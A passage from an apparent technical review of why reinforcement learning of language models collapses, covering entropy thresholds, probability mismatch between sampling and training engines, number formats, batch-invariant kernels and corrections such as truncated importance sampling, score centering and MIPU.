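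Results from a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, also suggest that the success rate matters. Its four checkpoints started with success rates of 35–41%, well above the threshold, and GRPO slightly improved all of them. One had an entropy of only 0.185, lower than that of the least trained Qwen checkpoint, but this did not hurt its results.

Aphale and Liu propose two checks. Before GRPO, they flag a checkpoint if its entropy at the start of an answer is below 0.18. During GRPO, they flag the run if the lowest entropy among five test prompts falls by more than half from step 10 to step 150. Stopping a flagged run at step 150 instead of 400 saves 62.5% of the reinforcement learning compute.

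The checks are rough. In the run used to set the thresholds, the entropy test flagged the checkpoint with 1.9 passes, which had the best average result in the final evaluation, and both tests missed the checkpoint with 3.8 passes, which had the second-worst. The 0.18 threshold also doesn't apply to Verma's figures, because Verma averages entropy over whole responses.

Two attempts to rescue the most heavily trained checkpoint failed. A KL penalty of 0.01 during GRPO lowered its peak pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1%, and it hurt the least trained checkpoint too. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token in the vocabulary, raised pass@1 before GRPO to 60.0%, the highest in the study, but the peak during GRPO was only 21.4%. Spreading probability over the whole vocabulary adds entropy without adding plausible alternative solutions.

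Each rescue attempt was a single run with one setting, so a different strength might have worked. Clip-higher was already in use at 0.28, which is further evidence that it isn't enough by itself. Aphale and Liu did not try Clip-Cov. Larger groups would help only up to a point, because even with 32 answers per prompt the threshold is 2.1%, still slightly above the collapsed policy's success rate.

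## Crashes traced to two engines computing different probabilities

Some runs collapse even though the starting model, reward and learning rate all look reasonable. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports four such collapses while using GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools. After a period of steady learning, the gradient norm suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. The team tried the standard fixes, and none worked.

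Each training step used 1,024 episodes, 16 for each of 64 prompts, and a learning rate of 0.000001. Some runs made one update from each batch, and others split the batch into four parts and made four updates. With one update per batch, there is no staleness and PPO's clip has no effect. Those runs also crashed, so the team began to suspect the software running the algorithm.

### Following the Qwen3-14B crashes

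Most reinforcement learning systems for language models use two programs. A sampling engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates responses as fast as possible, and a training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights and should give each token the same probability, but the probabilities differ slightly. Yao, Liu and colleagues measured this gap on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and pointed out that it makes supposedly on-policy training off-policy.

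If $\pi$ is the policy as the training engine computes it and $\mu$ is the policy as the sampling engine computes it, the intended gradient and the actual one are

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The second expression averages over responses from the wrong distribution. The KL divergence between the engines, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$, is a convenient measure of the gap. *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025) summarizes how much this divergence varied with the graphics processor.

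| Processor | KL divergence between the engines |
|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

The crashed runs used L20 processors. According to Lu, training that collapsed on an L20 could become stable immediately when engineers resumed it from a checkpoint on an H20. Since the algorithm was the same on both, this is strong evidence that it was not at fault. The ranges are less certain, because Liu and colleagues have since corrected several figure readings in their post.

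The mismatch is worst for improbable tokens. If a rounding error adds 0.1 to one token's score before the softmax, a token with a probability of 99% becomes only 0.1% more likely, but a token with a probability of 1% becomes 10% more likely. Lu describes much larger gaps, in which the training engine gave tokens probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than the sampling engine did.

Agents that use tools produce more of these tokens, because the text a tool returns is often unlike anything the model would write. *SimpleTIR* (2025) found that unfamiliar tool output in early turns lowered the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote in later turns. Even a small update can then make the importance ratios of such tokens explode, with or without a mismatch between engines. But exploding ratios can't explain the single-update crashes, where the ratio is always 1.

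Wang (2026), in *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch*, lists the warning signs from the ByteDance runs. Reward and the entropy measured by the training engine fluctuated abnormally. Perplexity under the training engine exploded at the same time as the gradient norm, which means the engine had come to assign very low probability to the sampled text. Lu also recommends logging the KL divergence between the engines.

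### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

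A language model computes each probability from many sums, and the order of addition can slightly change each result. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order changes during inference because the size of the batch changes. The lab rules out the common explanation, that the processor's cores finish at unpredictable times, because repeating exactly the same batch gives exactly the same result. With a large batch, a kernel (a small program that runs on the graphics processor) can let one core do the whole sum for each example. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. A prompt's probabilities therefore depend slightly on how many other prompts the engine is processing.

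The two engines would compute different probabilities even with equal batch sizes. The sampling engine writes one token at a time, while the training engine processes a whole response in parallel. The engines also use different kernels. For instance, Zhang, Ding and colleagues note that vLLM uses a faster, fused version of a normalization step. They also list the type of processor and the number of processors that share a calculation as causes. In mixture-of-experts models, the engines may send the same token to different experts.

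Developers sometimes sample with 8-bit numbers (FP8) because it is faster than sampling with 16-bit numbers, but they usually still train at 16 bits, which widens the gap between the two engines' probabilities. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that this combination produced a larger mismatch in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using FP8 for both sampling and training eliminated the mismatch that quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits) had caused, and made training faster and more stable.

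The two engines assign nearly the same probability to most tokens, as they did in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". But where the model wrote "that", the training engine's first choice was a colon followed by a line break, with a probability of 56%.

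*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that collapse often began with a few tokens in a response, or even one, whose probabilities differed sharply between the two engines. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling engine and as little as 0.01 in the training engine, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001.

Small rounding errors in random directions don't average out over a large batch, because the way the batch is sampled favors errors in one direction. The sampling engine draws a token too often when it gives that token a higher probability than the training engine does, and too rarely when it gives a lower one. For example, a token with a probability of 0.4 in the sampling engine and 0.01 in the training engine appears 40 times as often as it would if the training engine did the sampling.

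### Splitting the importance ratio

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, separate this error from staleness. With every probability conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, they write

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

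Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ use the same old weights in different engines, while $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ use the same engine with different weights.

Suppose the sampling engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training engine gives it 0.10, and an update raises the training engine's probability to 0.11. The mismatch factor is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, the staleness factor is 0.11/0.10 = 1.1, and the full ratio is their product, 0.55. Training code commonly recomputes the old probability in the training engine, which leaves the factor of 0.5 out of the loss. PPO then applies its clip only to the 1.1, which is well within the clip's limits.

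Multiplying by the missing factor would correct the token's own probability. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it wouldn't correct the distribution of the text before that token, which the sampling engine also generated.

Zheng and colleagues also explain why both factors need to stay close to 1. The reward belongs to the whole response, so an exact correction would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. Most training objectives treat the tokens separately, which amounts to replacing that product with a sum. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, the approximation is

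$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

For 1,000 tokens with $\delta_t = 0.0001$, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With $\delta_t = 0.001$, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. These examples assume that every error goes in the same direction. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but many reasoning responses are far longer than 1,000 tokens.

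### VeXact: removing the mismatch

A mismatch that grows before a crash may be a symptom of the crash rather than its cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current weights and that smaller updates suppress it. The paper recommends learning-rate decay for this reason. An unstable policy could therefore make its own mismatch worse. To show that mismatch causes collapse, an experiment has to remove the mismatch while changing nothing else in training.

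The zero-mismatch study that traced the Qwen sentence eliminated the mismatch with a sampling engine called VeXact, which gives every token the same probability as the training engine, down to the last bit. The two engines share one implementation of the model and the same batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size.

The cleanest comparison used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping. It makes only one update per batch, so stale samples could not affect the result. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. One run sampled with vLLM and the other with VeXact.

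The vLLM run improved until step 280 and then deteriorated. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME 2024. A smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts showed the same contrast. Only the sampling engine differed between the runs, so this comparison is much better evidence that the mismatch caused the deterioration than a graph showing the mismatch rising.

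Next, they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, making four updates per batch. With vLLM, they tried two ways of obtaining the old probability in the importance ratio.

| Sampling engine | Source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Same in both engines | Stayed at about 0.93 |
| vLLM | Training engine recomputes it | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
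| vLLM | Sampling engine supplies it | Fell to about 0.4 |

When the training engine recomputed the old probabilities, the usual KL measurements stayed close to those of the stable run for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Those measurements compare two policies in the same engine, so they do not detect differences between the probabilities that two engines compute.

The mismatch had nevertheless begun to distort the updates. The researchers looked at how far each token's contribution to the loss departed from its value at a ratio of 1:

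$$C = -(\rho_t - 1)A_t$$

Under VeXact, $C$ was the same whichever engine supplied the old probability. Under vLLM, $C$ stayed near zero with the sampling engine's probabilities but shifted with the recomputed ones, more for negative advantages than for positive ones. This bias is systematic, so a larger batch would not average it away.

Using the sampling engine's probabilities corrects the denominator of the ratio, but the optimizer still changes the policy as the training engine computes it, and some of those changes don't carry over to the sampling engine. The researchers recomputed the probabilities of past responses after each of the first ten updates on school mathematics problems. With vLLM, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens had moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, while with VeXact none had. The zero is surprising, because tokens share parameters and even a matched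 update can push some of them the wrong way. The experiment is brief, so it supports the explanation only weakly.

The evidence for the main GRPO result is stronger. The result held for three random seeds, and the researchers also ran the comparison on a second dataset and a small Llama model. The evidence from the 30-billion-parameter model seems to consist of one pair of runs. All of these experiments involved mathematics without tools, so they don't show directly that mismatch caused the Qwen3-14B crashes.

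*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* points out that the mismatch explanation doesn't account for why GRPO often collapses in multi-turn tasks with tools while PPO stays comparatively stable. The VeXact experiments don't settle this, because they did not include PPO with a value model. Mismatch can be enough to cause a collapse, but some collapses may have other causes.

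### A finer number format

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, kept ordinary engines but changed the number format to FP16. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses 8 bits for a number's range and 7 for its precision. The older FP16 format uses 5 bits for range and 10 for precision.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
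| Largest number | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | about 66,000 |

BF16's wide range is useful in pretraining because very small gradients can round to zero in FP16. Loss scaling mostly solves this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs less range because pretraining has already settled the typical size of the model's internal values. FP16's finer steps then make two engines more likely to round to the same result.

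In a test before any training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered competition mathematics problems, and the two engines computed different probabilities for its whole responses. The mismatch grew with response length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. The model solved about as many problems in either format.

The training test used the 1,460 problems in a standard mathematics set that the model already solved in 20% to 80% of 40 sampled answers. A sound training method should be able to reach nearly 100% on these problems. If it doesn't, the cause is unlikely to be impossible problems or a lack of successful examples.

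In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, and then collapsed. With one correction for the mismatch, BF16 training stayed stable but improved slowly and peaked at 95%. In FP16, even a basic policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%. It scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the corrected BF16 run. The choice of algorithm made little difference once training used FP16.

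Switching both engines to FP16 also changes the arithmetic of the gradients, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the instability. Qi and colleagues therefore left training in BF16 and raised only the precision of the sampling engine. Training stayed stable for longer, and with 32-bit sampling it didn't collapse. Since the gradients were still computed in BF16, this suggests that the mismatch was the cause. But 32-bit sampling was nearly three times slower, which made it impractical for large runs.

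Qi and colleagues saw similar benefits from FP16 in other training runs. A run that trained only small adapters collapsed in BF16 after about 600 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150. Both were stable in FP16. A 14-billion-parameter model learned faster in FP16, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained more stably. The researchers acknowledge that very large models might exceed FP16's limited range.

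Before each collapse, the mismatch between the two engines also grew, and for some tokens one engine gave a probability near 1 while the other gave one near 0, even though their weights were identical. Qi and colleagues suspect that the optimizer makes the engines' probabilities diverge, but they haven't established how.

They also call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. This is a little too strong, because VeXact removed the mismatch by making the engines round in the same way, without a finer format. A small experiment in *Defeating the Trainer-Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL* also suggests that agreement between the engines matters more than precision. It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a reward equal to minus the length of its answer, so the best policy was to stop at once. Training failed exactly when the two engines used different effective precisions.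 It could fail even when the training engine used the more precise 32-bit format, if the sampling engine used BF16.

### Batch-invariant inference

Thinking Machines Lab made the same case with batch-invariant kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. With these kernels, the sampling engine gives a response the same probabilities however busy it is. The simplest approach is to let one core do each sum, even when the batch is small and other cores are idle. The training engine can still add numbers in a different order, so the lab also had to make the two engines match.

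The lab then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning run. Training was unstable with ordinary inference and no correction, but importance weights stabilized it. Training was also stable when the engines matched, with a KL divergence of exactly zero between them. The lab's result agrees with VeXact's, and the run with importance weights shows that training can tolerate some mismatch if the algorithm corrects for it.

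Other developers have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding batch-invariant kernels to the SGLang engine. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a run on Qwen3-1.7B in which vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan matched exactly. According to Lu, exact matching improved stability, learning speed and final reward, but made the system about 2.4 times slower. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers often leave batch-invariant kernels off to keep the system fast.

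### Smaller models for finding faults

Tracing a fault like this can take almost as much compute as the failed run, because the symptoms may take hundreds of steps to appear. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for such faults in a smaller copy of a mixture-of-experts model. The method groups experts that have similar routing weights, tend to be active together and receive similar inputs, then keeps the most frequently used expert in each group. The rest of the model stays the same, and the copy can be used without further training.

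| Model | Experts per layer | Processors | Processor-hours per training step | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 128 | 16 | 0.573 | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, proxy | 48 | 8 | 0.255 | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, original | 256 | 512 | 426.7 | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, proxy | 16 | 64 | 12.8 | 58.5% |

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch by lowering the precision of a scaling factor that the sampling engine used to compute log-probabilities. In both the original Qwen model and its 48-expert proxy, the gap between the engines shifted and the KL divergence rose. The changes differed in size but were similar in direction and timing. A simpler proxy that kept the most frequently used experts showed the same signs, so detecting this fault didn't require the elaborate grouping. A proxy made by merging experts instead of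 removing them couldn't train stably.

In another test, reward stopped improving in both models when the policy's updates were switched off. This would happen in almost any model that can't update its weights, so the result is weak evidence of how faithful the proxy is.

The 33-fold reduction in cost comes from the DeepSeek proxy, but the mismatch test used the Qwen proxy, which cut the cost by a little over half. Engineers can already use such a proxy to check whether a suspected numerical fault changes the log-probabilities. But neither of the introduced faults led to a collapse or a gradient explosion, so the proxies have not yet reproduced a crash like those in the Qwen3-14B runs.

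## Clipping, reweighting and smaller steps as corrections for mismatched probabilities

Making the training and sampling engines match exactly slows down sampling, and FP16 reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. Many developers therefore accept some mismatch and correct the update for it. Most corrections start from the training engine's probability for a token divided by the sampling engine's, a factor that training code commonly leaves out of the loss.

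### Truncated and masked weights

This factor is the mismatch weight, $w_t = \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)/\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)$. Yao and colleagues proposed multiplying each token's part of the loss by it, up to a cap $C$. They call the method truncated importance sampling, or TIS. With PPO's clip, a token's part of the objective becomes

$$\min(w_t, C)\;\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

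In the earlier example, where the sampling engine gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the training engine gave it 0.10, the weight is 0.5. If the sampling engine had given it 0.10 and the training engine 0.40, the weight would be 4, and the usual cap would reduce it to 2.

The correction works only if the sampling engine returns the probabilities it actually used. vLLM did not return them directly at the time, so Yao and colleagues patched it. Five training libraries added TIS within three weeks. The team's later workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025), reports that TIS kept training stable even with heavily quantized sampling.

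Masked importance sampling (MIS) discards tokens or whole responses with extreme weights and keeps the exact weight for the rest. Later papers credit it to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), the ByteDance team behind the Qwen3-14B crash reports. The name covers several rules. One paper keeps tokens with weights between 0.5 and 5, while another discards tokens with weights above 2 but doesn't reweight the rest, so a failure reported for one version of MIS may not apply to another.

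*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested applying PPO's clip to the full ratio between the current policy and the sampling engine, using Qwen3-4B with 8-bit sampling. The clip discarded far more tokens than in the other runs, and the score never rose steadily. In the example above, the full ratio is 0.5 before the policy has changed. This is below PPO's lower limit of 0.8, so PPO ignores the token if its advantage is negative. Using a separate weight for the mismatch, without a cap, let the model learn, but the gradient norm spiked. TIS, which caps this weight, gave the best balance. The training library verl separates the two factors by tracking three policies: the one that generated the text, the one at the center of the clip, and the current one.

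### Weights for tokens or for whole responses

An exact correction multiplies all the token weights in a response, and the product quickly becomes extreme. If the logarithm of the weight averages 0.001 per token, each token has a weight of about 1.001. Over 4,000 tokens the logarithms add up to 4, so the response has a weight of $e^4$, or about 55. Truncating that weight at 2 discards 96% of it, and masking at 2 discards the whole response. If the average were −0.001, the response's weight would be about 0.018. In both cases, token-level truncation would leave the token weights unchanged because each is close to 1.

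Token weights avoid these extremes but leave the preceding text uncorrected. *Beyond Precision* derives a limit on the resulting error for rewards of 0 or 1. Without any correction, the gradient is wrong by at most

$$2B\Delta T^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the engines' distributions at any one token, and $B$ limits the size of a token's gradient. In the derivation, the mismatch at each token itself contributes an amount proportional to $T$, and the mismatch in the preceding text contributes one proportional to $T^2$. Exact token weights would remove only the smaller of the two. If responses grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the limit rises 16-fold, though the actual error may be far below it.

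Even token weights can be very noisy without a cap. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measured them on a mixture-of-experts model after training and calculated an upper limit on the error of the gradient estimate. The variance part of this limit was more than 20 times as high with exact weights as with no correction. The paper also shows where the extreme weights come from. If $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token,

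$$w = p + (1-p)\,e^{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The spread of $\epsilon$ hardly depended on how confident the model was, but its effect on the weight did. With $e^\epsilon = 3$, a token at 0.99 has a weight of 1.02 and a token at 0.10 has a weight of 2.8. A cap of 2 therefore cuts the uncertain token and leaves the confident one, although the engines disagree equally about both.

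The proposed remedy, calibrated importance sampling, sets the cap at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the caps for these two tokens are 1.01 and 1.9. This method had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models in the study. At first, the cap for almost certain tokens was so close to 1 that it truncated rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. Setting a minimum gap between the cap and 1 raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 34.8%.

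Sequence-level weights have the better theoretical justification, but they did worse than token-level weights in the long runs in *Beyond Precision*, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Without a correction, accuracy collapsed at about step 300. Several forms of truncation and masking delayed the collapse, but only token-level TIS prevented it. Most of the others eventually failed more completely than the uncorrected run.

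### CISPO and MiniMax's 32-bit output layer

A cap on the weight can also replace PPO's clip. MiniMax did this for its M1 model (2025) because PPO's clip was removing rare words such as "wait" and "however" from the training updates. These words often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. They start with low probabilities, so they soon reach the clip's limit, which is the same problem that clip-higher addresses.

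MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits the importance ratio and keeps the token's gradient:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, c_{\text{low}}, c_{\text{high}})\;A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

Training treats the clipped ratio as a constant. With an upper limit of 2, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5 gets a weight of 1.5, whereas PPO would ignore it. At a ratio of 5, the token would still contribute, with a weight of 2.

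However, CISPO never stops pushing a token's probability in the same direction, which can be a problem when the sampling engine lags many updates behind. In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) used CISPO's rule to train an agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and its final score was 0% in all three runs. Runs that combined token weights with PPO's clip averaged 75%.

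MiniMax also had a mismatch, which kept the reward from rising. Its developers traced the largest errors to the output layer, which turns the hidden representation into a score for each token. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision brought the two engines' probabilities closer together. CISPO addresses a separate problem, the removal of useful tokens from the update by clipping. *Beyond Precision* lists 32-bit output layers among the engineering fixes that did not prevent collapse in other projects.

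### Halving the learning rate when responses lengthen

*Beyond Precision* looks for a cause in the optimizer. In its collapsing run, the gradient norm and the mismatch between the engines rose together as training went on. The gradient should shrink as a model fits its training problems, so the paper interprets the rise in gradient norm as growing noise. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, which suggests that the mismatch was not just fixed rounding error. The lower rate also made learning much slower.

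Smaller steps help against noise because, to a first approximation, the progress from one update is proportional to the learning rate, while the penalty for noise is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the progress but cuts the noise penalty to a quarter. Smaller steps don't have this advantage against a consistent bias, because its main effect is also proportional to the learning rate and so shrinks only as much as the progress does.

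The number of passes over the data, which conventional schedules use to time cuts in the learning rate, was a poor guide to when training would collapse. A run with a quarter of the data collapsed later than the run with all of it. Response length was a better warning sign. At around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The team notes the step at which this happens, multiplies it by 1.8, and halves the learning rate each time that many steps have passed, down to a tenth of the original.

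| Model | Responses lengthen at step | Learning rate halves every | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 125 steps | Stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 204 steps | Stable, slightly better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 250 steps | Collapsed later than without the schedule |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90 | 100 steps | Little loss of accuracy |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90 | 160 steps | Best |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90 | 204 steps | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

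The factor of 1.8 comes from two closely related models, so it is a starting point for other developers. The schedule also prevented the collapse of a run with token-level masking and improved accuracy when the team added it to TIS. A run in FP16 collapsed at the constant learning rate but was stable with the schedule. That collapse conflicts with the results of Qi and colleagues, whose FP16 runs did not collapse, and suggests that a finer number format is not always enough to keep training stable.

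A lower learning rate would probably help whether the original fault was noise or bias, because it slows every change in the policy, including the lengthening of responses. The experiments therefore don't establish that noise comes first.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, asked why small numerical differences between two copies of the same model can make reinforcement learning collapse, even though supervised fine-tuning works well on text that a completely different model wrote.

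If every response to a task earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the updates from different tokens should cancel out on average. They don't cancel when the engine that samples the text and the engine that trains the policy give tokens different probabilities. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the training engine gives them 50% each while the sampling engine gives them 60% and 40%. Drawing the first token raises its score before the softmax by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, and drawing the second does the reverse. The average change in the first token's score is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so training moves the policy towards the sampling engine's probabilities.

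In general, if $s$ is the gradient of a token's log-probability (which statisticians call the score) and $\bar{s}$ is its average over the sampling engine's tokens, the expected update at one position is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The drift does not depend on which token led to the reward. With a fixed sampling engine, it would disappear once the policy matched the engine. But in reinforcement learning, the engine receives the new weights and adds its rounding errors again, so the gap reopens and the errors accumulate. GRPO reduces the drift by subtracting the group's average reward, but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive partway through a solution that is going well and negative partway through one that contains a mistake.

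An experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supports this explanation. Marek and Ryabinin trained the model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and slightly altered the sampling engine's weights. With rewards of 1 and 0, training was stable when the sampling engine never changed, but it was the least stable of any setup tested when the engine was updated from the policy after every step.

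Score centering replaces $s$ with $s - \bar{s}$, which makes the drift zero at every position. Exact importance weights would also cancel the drift, but capped weights leave some of it. Computing $\bar{s}$ exactly requires the sampling engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin instead store only those of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and use the training engine's rescaled probabilities for the rest. In their own software, this added less than 1% to the running time.

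The first comparison used a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a fixed random offset added to the sampling engine's weights. TIS was stable with the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 with the middle one and step 40 with the largest. Score centering was stable with all three. Since the offset stayed the same, training can evidently collapse even if the difference between the sampling and training weights doesn't grow, although the effect of that difference on the probabilities may have grown.

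They then trained the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics. With 8-bit sampling, even the uncorrected run was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also reduced the sampling engine's stored intermediate results to 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. In the harshest setting, with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, score centering reached 30%, TIS reached 12%, and every other method scored less than 5%.

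These results are good evidence that drift can cause a collapse, because removing only the drift prevented it. They are weaker evidence that score centering is worth adding to an ordinary run. Score centering was clearly better than TIS only when the mismatch was deliberately made severe, and responses were at most 1,024 tokens long. Marek and Ryabinin argue that a mild mismatch would do the same damage over a longer run, but they lacked the resources to test this, as the existing experiments already took about 6,200 processor-hours.

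### Making the sampling policy the target

Liang and colleagues argue that corrections of this kind improve the wrong policy. They make the model better as the training engine computes it, but users receive text from a sampling engine. If $J$ is a policy's average reward and $k$ counts the updates, the improvement that matters is

$$J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k) = \big[J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\pi_{k+1})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k)\big]$$

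The first bracket is what the model gains or loses when the new weights move to the sampling engine, a change that ordinary training never measures. The second is the gain that TIS is meant to produce.

Their method, monotonic inference policy update (MIPU), makes a TIS update, copies the weights to the sampling engine, and generates answers to a batch of validation problems. It then averages $\rho A$ over these answers, where $A$ is the answer's advantage and $\rho$ is the typical per-token ratio of the training engine's probability to the sampling engine's. If half the answers are right, with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.02, and half are wrong, with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.99, the average is 0.015. A positive value means the training engine gives the right answers relatively more probability than the sampling engine does, so part of the apparent gain may exist only in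 the training engine. If the value exceeds a small tolerance, MIPU restores the previous weights and optimizer state. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the tolerance starts at 0.001 and falls to zero over 100 steps.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with 8-bit sampling. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Stable in continued training |
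|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% | No |
| Discarding tokens with weights above 2 | 63.4% | 51.7% | No |
| Halving the learning rate | 65.7% | 52.2% | No |
| MIPU | 66.7% | 54.0% | Yes |

The gain over learning-rate halving is only 1 to 2 percentage points, so the difference in stability matters more. In a control experiment, a version that rejected 67% of updates at random still collapsed, while one that used the validation check rejected 54% and stayed stable. The benefit therefore came from choosing which updates to reject, rather than from making fewer updates.

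In practice, MIPU is TIS plus a check for suspicious updates, and the check depends on the quality of the updates it screens. Without TIS, the check prevented the collapse but lowered average accuracy on the 4-billion-parameter model to 62.8%, below plain GRPO. TIS alone reached 65.4%. Generating validation answers after every update also takes a lot of computation, and the work on rejected updates is wasted. Liang and colleagues give no running times. They acknowledge that the check can't guarantee a better sampling policy, since it measures disagreement between the engines and doesn't compare the new policy with the old one.

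The failure of learning-rate halving here is also relevant to the dispute about causes. Liang and colleagues followed the published rule, halving the rate every 234 steps for the larger model, but their 8-bit sampling created a larger mismatch than in the original experiments. If much of that mismatch acted as a consistent bias, smaller steps would have slowed the damage without removing it.

### Rounding errors and lag need different corrections

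Some of the disagreement disappears when experiments separate the two sources of mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps. In one set of runs, the sampling engine used 8-bit numbers and received new weights after each step. In the other, it used 16-bit numbers but kept its original weights throughout. The table shows accuracy on test puzzles, averaged over three runs.

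| Correction | 8-bit sampling | Outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Training with neither fault | 46.5% | 46.5% |

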